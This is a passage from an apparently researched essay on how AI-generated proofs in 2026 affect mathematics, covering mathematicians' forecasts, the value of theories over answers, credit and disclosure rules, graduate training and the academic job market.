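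Gowers worries most about mathematical culture. He asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills all the mathematicians and nobody else. Every book and paper would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and he thinks it would take decades to revive the subject. AI could lead to something similar if people stopped spending the years it takes to become experts. After a decade or two, there might be a vastly larger literature and no community of people who understood it.

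*Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* (Maggi, 2026) describes a "dark age" in which scientific output still rises spectacularly in the short term while independent human science suffers. Both warnings assume that mathematics could advance without people understanding it. In the pandemic, mathematics would stop, but in the version with AI the machines would carry on just as fast. People would still suffer a serious loss, because they would rely on the machines, and on the companies that own them, for nearly everything they knew about the subject, and would have great difficulty continuing it themselves if they had to.

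### Answers and theories

Other mathematicians reply that even an endless supply of theorems would leave out the best part of mathematics. OpenAI's October results barely touched the central problems of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that connect number theory with the study of symmetry. Calegari writes that even if the results had solved all of those problems, it would be naive to think this had "solved number theory", just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry. In his view, the central problems of a field only mark the most natural boundaries of what people understand, and solving them opens new areas to explore.

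People don't always go on to explore them, though. After the group theorist Dan Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, much of the interest in the subject faded. (The announcement was premature, and other mathematicians took two more decades to finish one case.) Rich questions remained, including John Conway's favourite: why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists at all. Calegari's own example therefore shows that mathematicians can lose interest in a field once its famous problem is settled, even when there is plenty left to understand.

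Calegari also says that a proof from the 1970s by Roger Apéry has inspired him for more than 30 years. Apéry proved that ζ(3), the value of the zeta function at 3, cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. ζ(3) is the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, which is about 1.202. Calegari says the proof's conclusion matters less to him than the deeper theory it hints at, which nobody has yet found.

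Klainerman's example is the search for formulas that solve polynomial equations. Equations whose highest power is x² have a well-known formula, and there are longer ones for x³ and x⁴. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula of this kind works for all equations whose highest power is x⁵. Évariste Galois then explained why by connecting each equation to the group of symmetries of its solutions, which determines whether the equation has such a formula. According to Klainerman, mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. A machine that proved Abel's theorem and stopped there would have given mathematicians a correct result but almost none of the advances that came from explaining it.

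On the panel at the July congress, Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He said that doing mathematics feels to him like exploring a landscape and looking for a story about it that will engage his colleagues, and that proofs are perhaps part of the story's grammar. Kontorovich gave the panel an example of such a story. For two thousand years people tried to work out whether Euclid's assumption about parallel lines follows from his other assumptions. The question seemed useless, but pursuing it eventually led to Einstein's general theory of relativity.

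These examples are convincing evidence that theories are worth more than answers, but not that only people can create theories. Machines have a practical reason to look for good concepts, since a well-chosen definition can shorten many later proofs. People might not find a machine's definitions natural, but the machine could still use them. Venkatesh says he doesn't see why a machine couldn't produce something he would find interesting. He thinks machines will quickly change what mathematicians value, so it may make little sense to ask whether a machine can satisfy today's values.

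Before the October results, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* observed that no AI had developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The Riemann proof does not clearly change this, since it seems to have needed only existing mathematics.

### Two forecasts and a reply

Jacob Tsimerman predicts that "AI will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years" in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), published the day he received his Fields Medal. In an interview the next day for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said he expected AI to become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He was sceptical when the interviewer suggested that building theories might be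 safe from AI, because people had first said that AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and later that it could solve competition problems but would never do research.

Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, told reporters there that he expected mathematicians to come up with the theories and frameworks while AI handled the technical details. As AI improved, they would redefine what counts as a technical detail. Mathematicians have always dealt with calculators and computers this way. In 2014 Jordan Ellenberg compared it to action heroes outrunning a fireball, which works only while the heroes are faster. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI thought that AI might or might not reach a ceiling in theory-building, and that the evidence so far fitted either outcome. This seems fairer than a confident prediction in either direction, because the failure of many earlier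 objections is a good reason to doubt the next one but doesn't prove that it will fail.

Klainerman wrote his October essay partly as a reply to Tsimerman, whose predictions he calls irresponsible because they demoralize young mathematicians. A demoralizing prediction can still be true, so his other arguments matter more. He objects that Tsimerman treats mathematics as a closed system, a fixed set of fields with lists of open problems. Such a system suits AI because people have already posed the questions and developed the concepts. But mathematicians also create new fields, often in response to questions from physics that they would never have thought of on their own.

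Klainerman also asks what the "loss function" would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. A loss function is the measure of error that a program tries to reduce as it learns, and nobody can write one down for ideas that don't exist yet. This is a good question for anyone who claims to know exactly how AI will learn to build theories, but Galois had no such measure either. People learn from existing theories and from noticing which new ideas turn out to be useful, and Klainerman does not show that a machine couldn't learn the same way. He also calls a future in which AI does all the theorem proving "far from today's reality". AI still wasn't doing all of it in December, but it proved the Riemann hypothesis the month after he wrote.

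Timothy Gowers is more cautious than Tsimerman about the timing. In his post on the Leiden Declaration, published on 26 July, he considers whether AI will surpass people at solving problems, and perhaps also at posing them, building theories and formulating definitions. "I do think all that will happen at some point", he writes. He thinks it might take only two or three years, but he doesn't rule out that people will be lucky enough to keep doing interesting research with AI for quite a bit longer.

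In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called them extraordinarily impressive but argued that AI could not yet be better than everyone at every aspect of mathematics, because at its speed it would then have produced a much bigger flood of results. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he also wrote in that post that he expects models to keep improving quickly. Eight weeks later OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. By Gowers's reasoning, this made the case that humans are better at proving theorems much weaker. It is weaker evidence about creating theories, since people had posed nearly all of the famous problems that AI had solved.

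Gowers admits to a pessimistic side, which makes him ask of every proposed role for people, "why do you think that AI wouldn't be able to do it?" Nobody has a very good answer for most of the roles mathematicians have suggested.

### Who decides what matters

Braverman proposes a role for people that does not depend on how good AI becomes. He thinks they should decide what mathematics is for, rather than only ask what will happen to it. Like the Fields medallists, he thinks proving a hard theorem is no longer a reliable sign of having done something important. Mathematicians therefore have to decide for themselves which questions are worth asking and what counts as good research. Braverman writes that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", though it can help mathematicians explore the options.

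Braverman happily accepts that this means moving the goalposts. He writes that if someone invented alchemy at noon and gold had lost its value by dinner, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. Tsimerman's complaint about moving goalposts was about predictions of what AI will be able to do, where changing the test after each failure is a way of never admitting a mistake, whereas Braverman is talking about what people value, and they may change their minds about that whenever they like.

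Being better at choosing problems is different from being entitled to choose them. A mathematician may claim to have better taste than a machine, or to be better at spotting which problems will lead somewhere, but this is a factual claim that could become false as machines improve. The right to decide what people will spend their money and attention on doesn't depend on having better taste, so it would remain even if a machine were better at choosing.

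Suppose a committee can pay for one of two projects. One has an 80% chance of settling a famous conjecture, and the other has a 30% chance of producing a theory that explains turbulence in fluids. If the committee cares twice as much about the theory as about the conjecture, the conjecture is the better choice, because 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.3 × 2. If it cares three times as much, the theory is slightly better, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.8. A machine might estimate these probabilities more accurately than any person, but the committee has to decide how much it cares about each result.

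A very good machine might predict what the committee cares about more accurately than its members could describe it. Even if the prediction were correct, it would only be useful advice, and the committee would still have to make the decision.

Braverman's argument leaves open who "us" refers to. The people who pay for mathematics or use it also care what it is for, so the right to choose can't belong to mathematicians alone. In practice, a company that owns the machines decides which problems they work on. The Simons Foundation reports that Tao, in his congress lecture, urged mathematicians to set their own rules about AI rather than let "external actors" do it. Gowers thinks mathematicians have more power than they realize. He writes that if they found a company's results dull, no amount of money would change their minds. That gives mathematicians influence over a company that wants their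 admiration, but very little over one that only wants theorems it can sell.

A right to choose is also of little use to people who don't understand the options. A committee that couldn't tell the conjecture from the theory would have to choose at random or let the machine decide. Braverman similarly writes that a community can credibly judge what matters only if plenty of its members do mathematics themselves. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to put deep understanding and judgement ahead of priority and publication records. Someone who wants people to direct mathematics therefore has a good reason to want them to understand it, even though machines could go on proving theorems either way.

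## Who would do the human work: training, credit and jobs

People who understand advanced mathematics need years of training, and most of them need a salary. Premise 5, that people's time is the scarce resource, doesn't guarantee either. Scarce skills often pay well, but only if somebody wants to buy them. There are not many jobs for harpsichord tuners, for example, even though very few people can tune a harpsichord.

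The number of readers can also shrink. In the made-up field where 100 readers understand 200 results a year, suppose each reader works for 25 years. Four retire every year, so the field must train four new readers a year to stay the same size. If it trains only one a year, it will have 70 readers after ten years, who will understand 140 results a year. In the long run it will have 25 readers. The machines' library would still grow by 600 theorems a year, so counting theorems would not reveal the decline.

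### The theorem economy

Bessis thinks the profession has made itself vulnerable to this kind of decline. He says that under its unwritten rules, "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative", and the best jobs go to the people who prove the hardest theorems. He calls this Hardy's curse, after the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as work for second-rate minds.

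Bessis grants that the rules worked well for a long time. Explanations are hard to compare fairly, but it is easy to see who proved a theorem first. Since a hard theorem was also a good sign of new ideas, departments that hired for theorems got ideas and explanations too. AI breaks this link between hard theorems and new ideas, and by October GPT-6 Astra was solving First Proof problems for about $5 each. If the profession continues to reward only theorems, Bessis writes, mathematicians risk being "demonetized" within a few years, even if people value understanding as much as ever.

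He also thinks whoever announces a result first removes other people's reason to explain it. His example is his own best theorem, which he added as a remark on the last slide of his last invited talk. He hoped a young mathematician would work it into a theory, but he had taken away the credit for doing so by claiming the theorem. He sees the same problem in Math Inc's formal proof of Viazovska's results. Volunteers had spent years on a careful formalization when the company announced its own, and they could expect little reward for cleaning up its code. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal mathematics, advised young people to choose less shiny projects that AI companies are less likely to destroy.

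Events since April only partly support Bessis. Liu, Rubinstein and others began writing readable accounts of the Riemann proof within days, although Alpöge had already taken the credit for proving it. But few results are that famous, and the backlog on the Erdős problems website fits Bessis's account much better. A mathematics professor who commented on Bessis's essay said colleagues did not seem to follow the code it describes, and added that mathematicians largely decide who gets public research money. If so, they can change what they reward, though others set the size of the budget.

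Several mathematicians have suggested new ways to assign credit. Gowers would give more credit to people who explain machine results and integrate them into the subject than to people who generate them, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, makes a similar proposal based on Thurston's complaint about "theorem-credits". Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would subtract from a paper's credit everything that standard AI tools could have done, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. Guo's rule would stop people earning credit for merely running an AI tool, but the credit left for people would shrink with every new model. If machines learn to explain well, the rule would give no credit for explanations either.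 It would also give none to a student who learns by proving a lemma that AI could have proved.

### Learning to read proofs without finding them

Mathematicians have mostly learned to understand proofs by trying to find them. If machines find the proofs instead, the next generation may never learn to read proofs well enough to follow the machines' work. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, includes this concern in his case for refusing to use AI in mathematics at all. He argues that close reading is no substitute for writing, because people build the mental structures they need for later work while writing out an argument. He asks readers whether they best understand a paper they refereed, a sketch on a napkin, or work they wrote up themselves.

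Some graduate students and postdocs report drawbacks to using AI in their own work. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 of them from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. One respondent sometimes asks AI to go through an argument step by step instead of struggling with it, and finds it harder each time to go back to struggling. Another compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which they can cross, trusting every plank, without ever having touched the rock in the valley or knowing why the bridge had to be there. A third gets stuck less often but has missed some obvious observations, because it is hard to look for a sixth idea when AI has just supplied five.

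Others had better experiences. One respondent reported understanding papers much faster now that they don't have to save their questions for an adviser. All of these accounts are self-reports. The survey did not test what anyone could do, and people can easily misjudge how much they are learning.

Some more systematic evidence comes from mathematics, but it predates current AI systems. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026) describes a 2014 study by Shepherd and van de Sande in which first-year undergraduates, graduate students and professors read unfamiliar mathematics. The professors more often read symbols for their meaning, noticed when they were confused, and made up examples as they went. Glickenstein adds that the professors differed from the students in more than how much mathematics they knew. So reading mathematics is a skill that people can lack even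 when they know the facts. But the study can't show that professors acquired this skill by finding new proofs, since they had also spent years reading and teaching.

A direct test would follow two groups of doctoral students, one that finds its own proofs and one that uses AI to find them, and later give both an unfamiliar proof to read. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would be slow. According to *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a paper on the future of mathematics departments, people usually need three to five years of hard work to internalize a deep piece of mathematics, and by then the AI systems in the experiment would be long out of date.

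Evidence from outside mathematics is mixed and less relevant. Glickenstein cites a study in which AI made customer-support workers, especially novices, more productive, and experiments in which people followed an AI's advice even when doing so was against their own interests. Both are about how people perform while using AI, but a future reader of proofs needs skills that remain without it. The Go players who improved after 2017 are a more encouraging example, but they still chose every move in their own games, whereas a student who lets AI find a proof skips the equivalent work.

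Students can still work through problems themselves, even if AI can solve them. They have always practised on problems that other people had already solved, and the young Timothy Gowers learned a lot from failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, rather than preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

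The bigger difficulty may be that the theorem economy no longer rewards students for struggling. One survey respondent wrote a first paper because an older student needed help with simple but tedious calculations. AI could do these now, but the respondent thinks advisers should give such projects to students anyway. A student who accepts one will compete for jobs with students who use AI to produce several papers in the same time. Another respondent, who avoids AI in order to develop as a mathematician, already has fewer publications than students who use it. A third has an adviser who expects heavy use of AI, which leaves less time for learning things slowly.

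Graduate programmes can protect some of the practice by changing what they test. Glickenstein wants exams to include flawed proofs for students to diagnose and claims with a missing assumption. An examiner could present the claim that if a number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. This is false for 6, which divides 4 × 9 but neither 4 nor 9, and a good student would see that the claim should require the number to be prime. Glickenstein would normally keep timed qualifying exams free of AI, but would let students use it in a dissertation if their committee approved, they disclosed it, and they checked the results independently.

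### Authors, disclosure and prizes

Rules about credit could encourage people to understand the proofs they publish, but most of the rules that institutions adopted or endorsed by the end of 2026 are about honesty and responsibility. The broadest set is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out of a conference of about 60 people in the Netherlands and was endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It recommends that authors disclose the automated tools they used, give those tools no credit, and take sole responsibility for the correctness of the arguments and the completeness of the citations. Authors should also look for the earlier work behind an AI's ideas, and say in the paper if they can't trace it.

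An author could follow all of this without understanding the proof, by relying on proof checkers. But the declaration's working group suggests that professional organizations might require a human description of the central arguments, which would take more understanding.

AI companies have not accepted the part about credit. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of the unit distance paper. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. A company can take responsibility, so this reasoning does not exclude OpenAI. In a reply to critics, reproduced in *Quick clarification on authorship*, OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of its proofs and argues that "claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system"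 would misrepresent the work. Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

OpenAI's objection is fair when no human contributed an idea, but human and AI contributions are not always so easy to separate. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper, though signed by the company, acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Honest attribution also puts young mathematicians at a disadvantage, because they need publications. One survey respondent has a couple of papers that mainly write up proofs found by AI, and considers them good for a CV but is not proud of them. Even if everyone is honest, human credit could fade because, as Bachman observes in *The Leiden Declaration*, mathematicians cite the results they use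 directly and seldom the results behind those. As AI proofs accumulate, the human work they build on will gradually disappear from the citations.

Disclosure of AI use has become much more common. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) examined all 152 papers that appeared in two fields during one week of September. About 40% reported some use of AI, and 35% reported using it for the mathematics itself. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to the same Quanta Magazine article. The three counts cover different sets of papers, and disclosure can rise either because more people use AI or because more of those who use it say so.

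Some of the increase is probably due to more people admitting that they use AI. *The Disclosure Tax* (July 2026) describes why authors kept quiet. Each gains by letting someone else disclose first, so everyone uses the tools and almost nobody mentions it. In De Bie's sample, 56% of the papers had no statement about AI use, and only 4% had one saying that no AI was used. De Bie wrote to every paper's authors to ask for a statement, and several promised to add one.

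Compulsory disclosure statements would remove the disadvantage of being the first to disclose. Springer has told the journal De Bie works for that it will require them for all new submissions by the end of the year. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for every journal and conference to require detailed ones. arXiv, where most mathematicians post their papers before publication, updated its rate limits in October. Its announcement, cited in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026), gives fair moderation and equitable access as the reasons. Rate limits can save moderators' time, but they don't show whether authors understand their own papers.

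The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, has stricter conditions. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The rules date from 2018, so the institute did not design them for AI. Even if a qualifying journal had published each 2026 proof on the day it was announced, the institute could not have considered the Navier–Stokes proof before September 2028 or the Riemann proof before November 2028. OpenAI says its Navier–Stokes proof settles the official problem but that it does not intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

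Weinreich proposes a system of credit based on understanding. Mathematicians could claim "co-ownership" of a paper, even years after publication, by showing that they understand it as well as an author is now expected to. Some papers might end up with hundreds of co-owners. He admits the system would take an immense amount of time, since explaining one paper in full can fill a graduate course.

| Rule or proposal | What a person has to do | Must that person understand the proof? |
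|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Disclose tools and take responsibility for correctness and citations | No |
| Springer's planned requirement | State how they used AI | No |
| Clay Mathematics Institute | Publish a solution that other mathematicians come to accept | Not explicitly |
| Tao's rule of thumb | Be able to give an expert-level talk on the result | Yes |
| Weinreich's co-ownership | Demonstrate an author's command of the paper | Yes |

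### Hiring by conversation

Departments could reward understanding without waiting for journals to change. Etingof and Gerovitch, who work at MIT, think AI will end what they call the "ownership culture" of mathematics, in which careers depend on priority and publication records. Because a paper no longer reliably shows what its author can do, they would rely more on talks, discussion, mentoring, collaboration and oral examinations when hiring mathematicians and assessing graduate students. *The Dialectical Theorem* similarly proposes that candidates should need excellent communication skills and a record of contributing to human understanding, though the material they communicate could come from AI.

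An hour of questions that a candidate hasn't prepared for is a good test of whether they understand a proof. A candidate who had learned everything from a machine could pass, and should, because the department would be hiring them for what they understand. But interviews favour people who think quickly and speak the language well. They would also take 1,800 hours of staff time if three mathematicians spent two hours with each of 300 applicants. A department would have to draw up a shortlist first, so it would probably still use publications and letters of recommendation to choose whom to interview.

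Weinreich would go further and reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI. Departments would have trouble enforcing this, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished paper how its author found the proof. One survey respondent already doubts that colleagues are truthful about how much they use AI.

### The evidence on jobs

Many young mathematicians doubt that there will be jobs for them. Two days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the start-up Axiom, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. He told them they might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist". Quanta Magazine reports that they reacted with anger and frustration, and that he couldn't get through a single slide without more questions. One student was unsure what to take away from the talk. Ono has an interest in the prediction because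 Axiom works on AI for mathematics.

The clearest figure comes from the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, in which 69.9% of the 266 people who answered the question said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and the researchers warn against treating it as rigorous data. It also measures intentions, and people often stay in careers they have thought of leaving. On the other hand, almost everyone replied before OpenAI released more than 700 papers on 6 October.

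Many respondents worried less about whether mathematics needs people than about who would pay them. One could not imagine anyone "willing to fund proof digestion on a large scale", and suspected that the idea came mainly from professors with permanent posts. Another expected administrators to choose AI over a year of a postdoc's time because the AI would cost a twentieth as much. A third asked how hiring committees would "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers". Among the 181 respondents who described how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% used at least some of their own money.

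Some were more hopeful. One welcomed the end of publish-or-perish and expected universities to value teaching and exposition more highly. Another found it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand for mathematicians, because more would be needed to keep up with it. This argument applies premise 5 to employment, but someone would still have to be willing to pay for the extra jobs.

Some senior mathematicians are also worried about students' prospects. Weinreich reports that Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career. A professor interviewed by Peter Hall for Scientific American was glad to no longer be a student and worried about the current ones. These are individual decisions and feelings, and there seem to be no figures yet for 2026 on advertised posts, doctoral applications or research grants in mathematics,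 so nobody can say whether the number of jobs has started to fall.

Etingof and Gerovitch expect demand for mathematicians to continue, though they think no meaningful long-term forecast is possible. Universities change slowly, and students still attend lectures in person although excellent ones have been online for years. Endowments pay for a noticeable share of mathematics posts, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. Society has long supported pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge rather than immediate use. They also say that people with doctorates in mathematics have always found good jobs elsewhere because of their analytical skills. This last reason is the weakest, since AI can do more and more analytical work.

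Teaching and endowments are convincing reasons to expect mathematics posts to survive the next few years, but they don't ensure that anyone in those posts studies new proofs. A professor can teach calculus well for thirty years without reading Liu's 700 pages. So the number of employed mathematicians could hold steady while the number of people who can read the latest mathematics falls. *The Dialectical Theorem* jokingly calls its hiring criteria the "Hiring Value Theorem" and leaves them to be tested in future hiring seasons. Departments had only begun to hire under the new conditions by December 2026, and the students who decide against a doctorate this winter will not be missing from the job market until the 2030s.
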